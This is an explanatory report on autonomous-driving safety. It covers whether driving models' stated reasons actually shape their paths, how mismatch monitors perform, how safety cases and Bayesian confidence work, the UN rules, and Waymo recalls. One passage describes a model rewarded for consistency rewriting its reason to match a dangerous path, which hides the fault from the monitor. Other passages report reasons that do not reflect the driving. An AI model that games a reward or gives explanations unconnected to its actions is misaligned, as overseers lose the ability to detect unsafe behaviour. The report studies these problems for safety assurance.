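The Alpamayo result probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the test recorded only whether the path ended to the left or right of the car's starting direction. On a right-hand bend, a car that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up to the right. In *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), people who could see the road layout judged that 74 of 100 paths from Alpamayo 1.5 matched the text. Those scenes included other manoeuvres, and the researchers had already excluded flawed reasons, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

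AutoVLA's text and path agreed on direction 93% of the time, but rewriting its decision moved the path by only 0.20 metres on the same dataset. The text and path may agree because they share a cause, such as the driving instruction AutoVLA receives. An instruction to turn left could produce both the words "turn left" and a left-hand path, even if the words had no effect on the path.

If a driving model's stated reason determines its path, the two must match. But they can also match when the model computes the path without using the reason. The only way to show that the reason made a difference is to change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the path changes.

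### Changing the scene

Researchers can also test whether a reason depends on what is in the scene. For the three models tested on PhysicalAI-AV, the KAIST researchers who edited the reasons also erased objects the models had named, 104 to 164 per model, along with their shadows and reflections. None of the new reasons treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images.

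The paths did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first gave a stopped truck as its reason for moving right. With the truck erased, it gave a reason for moving left, but its path barely changed. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

Erasing the object a model names can show that its stated reason is false, but not that it left out another cause. If a car brakes partly because of painted stripes and its explanation mentions only the pedestrian, engineers also have to erase the stripes to detect the omission. A full comparison would involve erasing each visible object in turn, listing those that change the car's path, and checking that list against the explanation.

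Chembu and colleagues tested a related ability by asking models which objects matter. They counted an object as a cause if removing it would change the car's motion, and as a distractor if it had no plausible influence. Ten driving models and three general-purpose ones were each asked up to 7,285 questions about causes and hypothetical changes. The best model scored 70.6% and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Answers that the scoring software couldn't read counted as wrong, so scores below chance may partly reflect formatting. On average, the driving models were less accurate about distractors than about causes, which suggests they tend to give conspicuous objects too much importance.

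Models that answered more questions correctly did not predict paths more accurately; the correlation between answer accuracy and path error was −0.1. With only 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Comparing models also can't show whether any one of them uses its stated reasons when it drives.

Foutter and colleagues added hazards to 66 scenes, such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists. An AI judge rated Alpamayo 1.5's text as an appropriate response in 17% of cases and its path in 15%, but both were appropriate for the same reason in only 5%. In one scene, the text called for yielding to a fallen cyclist, but the path steered without slowing down. The models had not trained on such AI-generated images, so these rates are poor estimates of how they would respond to real hazards. The results do show that a model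 can write a correct sentence about a hazard without responding to it correctly.

### Mismatches as a warning

A model's stated reasons can be useful for monitoring even if they don't cause the path it plans. If the stated reason is "stop for the pedestrian" but the planned path continues at full speed, at least one of them is wrong, and the car could slow down or save a recording for engineers.

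Yu and colleagues tested this idea on 150 pairs of reasons and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 generated in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first judged whether each reason fitted the scene, called for a safe manoeuvre and made logical sense, and 100 reasons passed. The table shows how safe the paths paired with those reasons were.

| | Unsafe paths | Safe paths |
|---|---|---|
| Path matches the reason | 2 | 72 |
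| Path does not match | 7 | 19 |

An unsafe path was about ten times as likely when the model's stated reasons did not match its driving, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. But even a monitor that detected mismatches perfectly would miss 2 unsafe paths and raise 19 false alarms for every 7 unsafe paths it caught.

Automatic monitors are less accurate than that. Yu and colleagues tested four language models as monitors and scored them with F₁, which is close to 1 only if a monitor finds most mismatches and most of its alarms are correct. The models scored 0.56 to 0.62 when given only the path's coordinates, and 0.65 to 0.82 when also given the path's position relative to the lane.

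In a car, nobody would be available to remove the flawed reasons first. A third of the original 150 reasons were flawed, including 26 of the 42 about lane changes. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so this isn't the failure rate in ordinary driving, but an automatic monitor would still have to assess whether a reason is sound as well as whether it matches the driving. False alarms matter less in offline analysis, where engineers can use mismatches to decide which recordings to examine first.

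A model can give a fluent, plausible reason based on something that isn't there. Of the 50 flawed reasons, 43 contained claims that the images did not support, such as describing a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead. Developers can check each named object against a separate detector, ideally one that uses lidar or radar. This would catch invented objects, but it would help less when the model misses a pedestrian. The model might then give "the road is clear" as its reason and plan a path straight ahead, so the reason and the path would match. The same network produces both, so they can share its mistakes, much like two channels with a common cause of failure.

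Generating a 40-token reason adds 70 milliseconds to Alpamayo-R1's computing time, raising the total from 29 to 99 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, the car travels 1.2 metres in those 70 milliseconds. NVIDIA considers the total acceptable because the usual limit is about 100 milliseconds. A 400-token reason would take 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel nearly 12 metres at the same speed. To limit this delay, developers can keep reasons short or generate them only in difficult situations. They could also have the model produce the path without waiting for the text, which it would generate in parallel for the monitor, but then the text could not influence the path.

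NVIDIA's experiments with a small version of Alpamayo-R1 show how training can go wrong by rewarding agreeable wording. An AI judge graded the model's reasons from 0 to 5, and a set of rules checked whether its paths matched them.

| Training | Quality of reasons | Match between reason and path | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Added reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
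| Added rewards for good reasons and matching paths | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

When the model was rewarded only for giving good reasons, its reasons improved but matched its driving less well. Someone reading only the reasons would have thought the model had become easier to understand. Also rewarding agreement between the reasons and the driving solved this problem.

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic to check each link from scene to reason to path. In about 20,000 German scenes, every link was consistent in 61% of outputs, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The path error was slightly larger, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17. The gain is somewhat uncertain because Google's Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the final results.

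Rewarding a model when its reasons match its path can also make monitoring less reliable. The model can earn the reward by changing a bad path to match a good reason, or by changing the reason to match the bad path. In the second case, the path is still dangerous, but the monitor can no longer detect the problem from a mismatch. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's test out of training and by editing the reasons again after each software update to check whether the path still responds to them.

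## How is the evidence combined in a safety case?

A developer may have tested two sensing channels, run a million simulated crossings and checked whether the driving policy relies on false cues. This work produces separate reports, which the safety case combines into one argument. A small invented example shows how this works.

### A small case for pedestrians

Suppose a driverless car serves one city, on streets with speed limits up to 60 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not in snow or thick fog. It has a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel, and its learned driving policy also receives the camera images. "The car avoids pedestrians" is too vague to test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a top claim identify the system version, the operating domain and the acceptable risk, among other things. Here that might give:

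*In this operational design domain (ODD), release 12 of the automated driving system (ADS) hits fewer than one in 50,000 unobstructed pedestrians who walk into its path at up to 5 km/h.*

If the car meets such a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles, the claim allows one collision in 50 million miles. The car can hit her because it fails to detect her, or because it detects her and responds badly, so the developer sets a limit for each:

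- **Detection.** Engineers labelled 300,000 pedestrians in recordings. The camera channel missed 300 of them, and the radar-lidar channel detected all 300. By the zero-failure bound, the two channels together miss fewer than 10 in a million.
- **Response.** In a million simulated crossings, the car hit nobody it could have avoided, which gives a limit of 3 in a million. Track tests showed that the simulator reproduces at least 90% of real failures, so the limit for real crossings is 3.3 in a million.

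The total is 13.3 in a million. The top claim allows 20, which leaves 6.7 for other causes, such as failed brakes.

The argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the UK's defence research laboratory use five kinds of step, and this case contains all of them. Concretion turns "avoids pedestrians" into a rate. Decomposition splits the claim into detection and response, and calculation adds up the two limits. Substitution uses simulated crossings in place of real ones, and evidence incorporation attaches the test logs.

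Each step needs a side claim to justify it. The side claim for the decomposition is that missed detections, bad responses and the small reserve cover every way of hitting such a pedestrian. The case also rests on assumptions, which are claims the developer accepts without evidence. One is that the channels detect a person stepping off the kerb as reliably as one standing on the pavement. Another is implicit in the wording of the top claim, which would not cover the woman whom the Cruise car hit, because another car had knocked her into the lane.

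### A reason to doubt each link

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. The table lists one for each link in the pedestrian case.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one channel detects the pedestrian in time | 300,000 labelled pedestrians, none missed by both | People labelled the camera images, so they never counted anyone too dark to see in them | The same count with a thermal camera on the test cars |
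| The car then brakes or steers in time | A million simulated crossings | Simulated pedestrians never turn back halfway | Recorded crossings, used to add the missing behaviour before a rerun |
| The simulator reproduces at least 90% of real failures | 29 failures on a track, all reproduced | Every track run was on dry asphalt | Paired runs on a wet surface |
| The policy brakes for the person, not the painted stripes | 3,000 recorded crossings with the stripes erased; the car braked in all of them | The image editor left a smudge, and the policy braked for that | The same edit with the person erased too; the car should not brake |
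| The car recognises when it is leaving its ODD | Test drives into fog banks | Real fog often thickens gradually | Drives in thickening fog, with a separate visibility meter |
| Results on the road match the predictions | 5 million driverless miles without hitting a pedestrian | Most of the miles came from release 11 | Near misses from release 12, compared with its own predictions |

Explanation has a different role here from the other evidence. The 3,000 edited crossings address the concern that the car might pass in simulation because most simulated pedestrians use marked crossings. They are not used in the calculation of 13.3 in a million.

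All six defeaters in the table are what Bloomfield and colleagues call undercutting, because they weaken the support for a claim without showing it to be false. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. For example, if the car hit three people in its first 10,000 encounters, better simulation logs would not be enough, and the developer would have to change the car or withdraw the claim.

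An answer to a defeater can have defeaters of its own. A thermal camera detects people by their warmth, so on a very hot day it may not distinguish them from the road. The developer has to stop somewhere, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that in many situations this means judging that the remaining doubts are no longer significant. They suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false, as one way to find doubts missing from the original case.

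### What the standards and methods add

Waymo (2025) wrote that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment. However, several existing standards and methods would each improve a different part of the pedestrian case.

UL 4600, the US safety standard, helps most with finding omissions. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes it as prompting engineers with questions such as "Have you considered this?" Such a question might lead the developer to notice that the top claim leaves out a child who runs. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026), UL 4600 also requires the case to cover infrastructure, software tools and safety culture as well as the vehicle.

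ISO/TS 5083 focuses on designing, verifying and validating an ADS. Mudunuri and colleagues list risk criteria and validation metrics among its contributions, so it is relevant to setting a limit such as one in 50,000 and to choosing tests that could show the car meets it. They recommend using the two together.

The University of York publishes two methods with reusable argument patterns. AMLAS is used to argue that a single machine-learning component, such as the pedestrian detector, meets the safety requirements engineers have given it. SACE covers the whole autonomous system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the top claim into one that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and another that it remains safe outside it. For the second claim, the pedestrian case has only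 a row about recognising the edge of the ODD. Under SACE it would also need an argument about what the car does in the fog before it has stopped.

SACE also marks where an argument needs separate support to show that one of its inputs can be trusted. One such input is the list of hazardous scenarios. If the list is incomplete, the case can be weak even when the developer shows that the car handles every scenario on it. SACE covers only work done before deployment, and it takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

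The Open Autonomy Safety Case continues after launch. Edge Case Research, a US safety company, built it around three claims: the organisation is trustworthy ("Live It Right"), the design is safe ("Engineer It Right") and operation stays safe ("Operate It Right"). Evidence supports each claim before launch, and engineers attach a safety performance indicator to warn them if the claim may have become false. In the pedestrian case, they could track how often only one channel detects a pedestrian. If that rate doubled after a software update, they would have reason to doubt the limit of 10 in a million before anyone was hurt, and the developer might have to take the fleet off the road.

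Wagner and Carlan accept that a developer will launch before it has enough crash data for high confidence. They ask instead for good engineering, testing, safety culture and feedback from the road. This is realistic, but it could excuse a weak product at launch. They therefore reject the argument that a developer may set low initial targets because later updates will fix the bugs. They also concede that indicators and automatic checks of each change take a lot of time to build.

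### What Waymo and Aurora publish

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* how Waymo structures its safety case, and call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper". For each acceptance criterion, the company makes two subclaims: the criterion is reasonable, and credible evidence shows that the ADS meets it. Engineers write the supporting arguments in a table with columns for the context, the argument, the evidence, its limitations and the alternatives they rejected. The last two columns are meant to counter confirmation bias, since people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

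Outsiders can read the template, the twelve release criteria and many research papers on individual methods, but the completed case is not public, and the evidence column links to internal documents. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the limitations column for pedestrians lists a serious gap or a trivial one.

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had reviewed how it manages and assesses its safety case. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff, and found that the programme followed an industry best practice and met ISO 15026-2, the standard for assurance cases. The audit is good evidence that Waymo has a proper process and uses it. But a developer can follow a proper process and still reach a wrong conclusion about pedestrians, and Waymo does not claim in the announcement that the auditors repeated any test of the car.

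Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, publishes more of its argument. According to Wagner and Carlan, it has released the first four levels in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw claims as a tree. The five main claims are that the vehicle drives proficiently, is fail-safe, improves continuously and withstands foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. The framework came from Uber's self-driving unit, which Aurora bought after one of the unit's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg. Readers can check the tree for missing claims, but its top levels do not show whether the evidence below them is good. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) similarly criticizes the notation for offering little guidance on whether evidence is sufficient.

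### Scoring claims and evidence

Two papers presented at SAE International's 2026 congress address that gap. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) describes Waymo's method, which gives each claim two scores, one for procedural support (whether a written process exists) and one for implementation support (whether people followed it). Assessors rate the status of each piece of evidence separately. For the simulator in the pedestrian case, they would ask whether the company has a rule requiring comparison with track tests, whether engineers applied it to release 12, and what state the resulting report is in.

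These scores are better suited to revealing missing tests than wrongly chosen ones. Schnelle and colleagues call the method "not conclusive on its own" and intend the results mainly for Waymo's internal decisions.

In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) proposes a method for assessing other companies' safety cases and reports applying it to several developers. Assessors trace the argument to cases that experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and then rate the quality of the evidence. Tracing helps assessors quickly find claims that the developer forgot. But if the reviewed case lacks the same claim, tracing will not reveal the gap, and every developer who used that case as a model may share it.

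### Cars that take instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model may accept instructions in ordinary language, which creates a danger the pedestrian case has not covered. A passenger running late might say "go now" while someone is still on the crossing.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a research model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator. They began with a standard hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong in nine situations such as overtaking, reversing and driving through an intersection. They then added "safe events", the expected results of obeying harmless instructions. From these they derived two argument patterns. The developer uses one to show, for each situation, that the model rejects dangerous instructions, and the other to show that it accepts suitable ones.

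The second pattern matters for safety as well as convenience. A model that ignored every instruction would pass the first test, but it would also ignore a passenger who shouted "stop, there's a child". Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the scene, so developers have to label combinations of instruction and scene, and there are far more than nine of these.

The patterns are a sensible starting structure, but the SimLingo case provides no evidence about real cars, because its stated context is a simulator with randomly behaving traffic. Yu and colleagues leave explainability to future work, along with ambiguous and malicious instructions, so the patterns don't yet show how a developer could use a model's stated reasons as evidence.

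### How sure is the whole case?

In the pedestrian case, the limits on joint misses, simulated collisions and the simulator's accuracy each hold with 95% confidence. The total of 13.3 in a million is right only if all three hold. If their chances of error are independent, the confidence that all three hold is 0.95³, or about 86%. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and their chances add up to 15%, which leaves 85% confidence, so assuming independence makes little difference with three limits.

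The relationship between doubts about different claims matters more in a full safety case. Suppose the case depends on 20 claims, each held with 95% confidence. If the doubts are independent, multiplying gives an overall confidence of 36%. If one shared cause accounts for all the doubt, overall confidence is 95%. In the worst case, where no two claims can be false together, it is zero. The same scores are therefore compatible with almost any overall confidence.

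Bloomfield and colleagues say the "calculus of confidence" is still a research topic. One proposal, *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), combines belief theory with a Bayesian network. Belief theory lets an assessor record ignorance separately from doubt, for example 70% support for a claim, 10% against it and 20% undecided. The network then carries these values up to the top claim. This reflects the assessor's view more accurately than counting the undecided 20% as support or doubt, but someone still has to estimate how strongly the claims depend on one another.

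### When evidence shares a weakness

Multiplication is most misleading when two pieces of evidence support the same claim. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its car responds safely to pedestrians. It runs two test programmes, one that compares the car with a reference driver and one that estimates its crash rate. A safe car would pass both, and an unsafe car would pass each one 10% of the time.

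After one pass, the odds are 10 to 1 that the car is safe, or 91%. If the test programmes are independent, an unsafe car passes both only 1% of the time, and two passes raise the probability that the car is safe to 99%. If both programmes use the same simulator, and there is a 5% chance that it hides the car's fault completely, an unsafe car passes both about 5.3% of the time, and two passes raise the probability to only 95%. A third programme on the same simulator would leave it at 95%, whereas a third that was independent of the first two would raise it to 99.5%. The same problem arises when two sensor channels are correlated.

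Shared labels can also leave the same gap in several pieces of evidence. Suppose labellers are instructed to skip anyone sitting or lying on the ground. The developer trains both channels on those labels, so both learn to ignore such people. It also tests them on those labels, so the results don't count this as a miss. The 3,000 edited crossings come from the same labelled recordings. The three pieces of evidence agree, but none of them covers a person who has fallen in the road. The same problem can arise if the track and simulation teams take their scenarios from the same list.

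*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such dependence, and also warns that different pieces of evidence may be valid under different conditions. If the track results hold only on dry roads and the labelled recordings contain no winter nights, the combined argument holds only for dry roads outside winter nights, which is much narrower than the ODD in the top claim.

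Driverless miles are the best check on all these shared weaknesses, because real pedestrians do not come from the developer's list, labels or simulator. But there are rarely enough miles. At one relevant pedestrian per 1,000 miles, 5 million miles contain 5,000 encounters. If the car hit nobody, the upper limit on the collision rate is about one in 1,700 encounters, which is 30 times weaker than the top claim. Supporting that claim with road data alone would require 150 million miles.

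### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a limited number of miles driven with earlier confidence from design and simulation. Reliability researchers at City, University of London, developed much of the method. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. The conservative version needs only one statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is no higher than a tenth of the human rate", and assumes the worst case for everything the statement leaves open.

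Let θ be the prior confidence that the death rate is at most ε per mile, and let *p* be a higher rate that the developer wants to rule out. After *n* miles without a death,

confidence that the rate is at most *p* ≥ θe^(−ε*n*) / (θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*))

The formula assumes that a good car has a rate of exactly ε, the highest that counts as good, and that a bad car has a rate just above *p*. These two rates are the hardest to tell apart from a record of driving without a death.

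Here *p* is the death rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε is a tenth of *p*. The table lists the number of miles without a death that the developer needs for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers.

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most ε | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
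| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

The zero-failure bound, which uses no prior confidence, requires 275 million miles. Compared with that, a prior confidence of 90% reduces the required driving by nearly three quarters, and a prior of 50% doesn't reduce it at all. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of 95% differ slightly in meaning.

The prior must also be about a rate better than the target. If the developer is 90% confident only that the car is no worse than human drivers, then ε equals *p*, the two exponentials cancel, and confidence stays at 90% however far the fleet drives. In the worst case, the good car and the bad one are almost equally dangerous, so a clean record can't show which one the developer has.

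With the two rates in the example, one death multiplies the odds that the car is the bad one by ten. If it happened within the 76 million miles, confidence that the car is the good one would be 66% or less, instead of the 95% reached with no deaths.

The 90% is open to the objection that someone invented it, since no experiment yields it. The choice matters because, as the table shows, a developer who writes 95% instead needs no miles. If the figure came from two test programmes on one simulator, a developer could honestly arrive at 95% by multiplying their results as if they were independent. Stating a guess as a number can also lead readers to trust it more than they should.

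Defenders can reply that every launch decision contains such a judgement, and that writing "adequate" instead of a number only hides it. When the number is stated, an assessor can replace it with another, such as 70%, and check whether the conclusion still holds. A developer can also test its own judgement on common events. If it has predicted a limit on minor crashes with 90% confidence for each of 20 releases, about 18 of those limits should have held. If only 12 did, its other figures deserve less trust.

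The reply works for sensitivity checks, but less well for the top claim. Accurate predictions about minor collisions are weak evidence that predictions about deaths are accurate. The method is most useful for showing that a case depends on its prior. A launch decision that is justified with a prior of 90% but not with one of 80% has very little support. The miles must also be new, so that the developer doesn't count the same evidence twice, and come from an unchanged system, so that one release isn't credited with another's record.

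### The UN rules

In June 2026, a UN forum approved two sets of rules under which an outside authority would examine arguments of this kind. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve a vehicle before its maker can sell it, such as the members of the EU. The second, a global technical regulation, is a common text for the parties to a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States and China. Each of those governments decides how to bring it into its own law.

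Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, calls the safety case its "center of gravity". The other requirements supply or check the evidence:

- **Safety management.** The manufacturer runs a system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with regular independent audits from inside and outside the company.
- **Testing.** Authorities judge whether the test environments, real and simulated, are suitable and may ask for demonstrations or more tests.
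- **In-service reporting.** The manufacturer monitors its vehicles, investigates safety-relevant events, reports them to the authorities and updates its list of hazards. Each vehicle carries a data recorder.

For the pedestrian case, this would give an assessor access to the logs behind the figure of 13.3 in a million, which the public versions of company frameworks do not offer. However, the draft sets few numbers. It requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but leaves the manufacturer to propose a limit such as one in 50,000. How well this works will depend heavily on whether authorities have the staff and expertise to dispute the proposed limit.

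The UN lists Regulation No. 185 as a draft until at least the end of January 2027, so in October 2026 no country can yet approve a vehicle under it. UN News reported in June that the new rules should take effect in about a month, which does not match the timetable for this regulation. UN News names Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States as supporters, but supporting the text does not oblige a government to apply it. The EU already approves driverless vehicles under its own 2022 regulation.

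In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, which must by law be specific and objective. A flexible safety case fits that system badly, and Sidley expected the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the federal regulator's authority over driverless vehicles and aims to replace the differing state rules. For now, states have much of the say over where the cars may operate. In California, Waymo needed the motor vehicle department's approval to extend its ODD to San Diego and Sacramento. It received that approval in November 2025 and then asked the utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

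## What have recalls shown about these safety arguments?

A developer can keep its safety case private, but a US company that recalls its vehicles over a safety defect has to describe the defect in a public filing. Waymo has recalled its fleet over cars that passed stopped school buses and cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions from either problem, so neither would stand out in its low overall crash rate. Both still count against a claim that the cars behave safely, because children and road workers were in or near the places where the cars should not have been.

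### The school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Austin school district later documented 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, one of them while a student was in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's schools reported six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

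Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, when a car had slowed or stopped for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

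According to this account, the fault lay in interpretation and planning. The cars had already begun to yield to the bus, so they had detected it, and Waymo wrote that the sensors kept working throughout. A second sensing channel would therefore have made no difference. The explanation may not cover every case, because if Atlanta's count starts with an incident in May, at least that one happened before the August release.

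According to the filing, Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event, which led to no citation, on 22 September. In October its engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of illegal passes. On 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule, and by 17 November all 3,067 affected vehicles had it. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. It filed the recall on 10 December.

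Waymo's chief safety officer said the update had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But the Austin district told CBS News that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December, after the date of the fix (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

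### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This comes from the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

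The known error in this case was the remote assistant's answer. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant was wrong, nor has it reported what video the assistant had or what the car's own software had concluded about the signals. It is therefore unclear whether the car would have stayed stopped without an answer.

The design of the referral system matters as much as the assistant's judgment. Suppose cars refer one bus encounter in ten to an assistant, and assistants wrongly answer "No" once in 200 referrals. Even if the software never made a mistake on its own, the fleet would illegally pass one bus in 2,000. A developer could reduce that rate by having the car move only when the assistant and the car's own perception both conclude that the signals are off. More cars would then stand in the road, but waiting needlessly beside a school bus is a less serious mistake than passing it illegally.

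### Did the bus remedy work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. It had found that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which every car had the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

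The later incidents show that the update did not end the illegal passes, but it may still have made them less frequent. The count alone can't settle this because it doesn't include how many buses the cars met. For example, if a fleet made 20 illegal passes in 20,000 encounters before an update and 30 in 60,000 after it, the number of passes rose but the rate halved.

These events also don't show that the original fault remained. The January event involved an answer from a remote assistant, and NHTSA opened the query partly to identify the causes of the others. In the recall filing, Waymo wrote only that it released the update after "successful validation", without describing the tests or how many encounters they included. The query was still open at the start of December 2026.

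### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. The spring incidents in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as Waymo amended it in July. The autumn counts and the size of the November recall come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which is a weaker source because it is a car site's summary of the later filing.

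| Date in 2026 | Closed-lane incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has changed how it handles closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again and recalls 3,871 vehicles in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | California bans driverless freeway operation on 11 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Waymo files a second freeway recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles |

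Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and between cones marking a closed lane in the Bay Area. Waymo wrote that the Bay Area cars had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning fault and the second is a sensing or interpretation fault, but Waymo didn't specify how many cars had each. The filing also doesn't show whether the cameras failed to capture the signs or the software misread them.

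Engineers could settle part of this with the replay test that crash investigators can use. They would erase the other hazard from the recording and replay it. If the car still drove between the cones, avoiding that hazard was not the reason it did so.

The filing mentions no injuries or collisions in the spring incidents, but one passenger told CBS News that in May his car sped up through a construction zone while police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

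Waymo's remedy addressed both possible faults with software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one, although it had not blamed the assistants for the incidents. The company decided on the recall on 8 June, began installing the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

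On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that Waymo had already taken corrective action over incidents in May, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

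The ban applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter (2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. In late November, Waymo was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents that led to the second recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

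Waymo's public description of the autumn fault is even less specific. The company refers to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving, but readers can't tell from this whether the June software left the old faults in place or the cars ran into a new one. A claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes was false either way, but the engineers writing the next remedy need to know which it was.

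A companion recall on the same day did follow a collision. In May, a Waymo car stopped at a police officer's signal, then moved off after something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and hit another vehicle. The car had responded correctly to the signal at first, so this too looks like a fault in interpretation or planning. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, six months after the crash.

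### An indicator with consequences

Recalls come after a claim in the safety case has failed in public. A safety performance indicator is meant to reveal the failure earlier. It is a measurement tied to one claim, with a threshold at which the developer has to stop relying on that claim. The indicator helps only if the developer must then restrict operation, revise the argument, or both. The new UN rules would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and report safety problems, but each company would still have to choose useful indicators.

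A developer might claim that its ADS illegally passes fewer than 0.1 stopped school buses per 1,000 encounters, where an encounter is any approach to a bus for which the law requires the car to stop. The developer should count every illegal pass, whether or not anyone issued a citation. Waymo's first known illegal pass led to none. The count also can't rely on the cars' logs alone, because a car that fails to recognise a bus will record neither an encounter nor a pass. Many school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, and a sample of that footage would provide a separate check.

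Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week (2026). If that means 2,000 relevant encounters a week, Waymo's cars had about 14,000 in the roughly seven weeks spanned by the 12 citations in its filing, or about 0.9 citations per 1,000 encounters. This rate is rough because the number of encounters is a guess and some passes went uncited.

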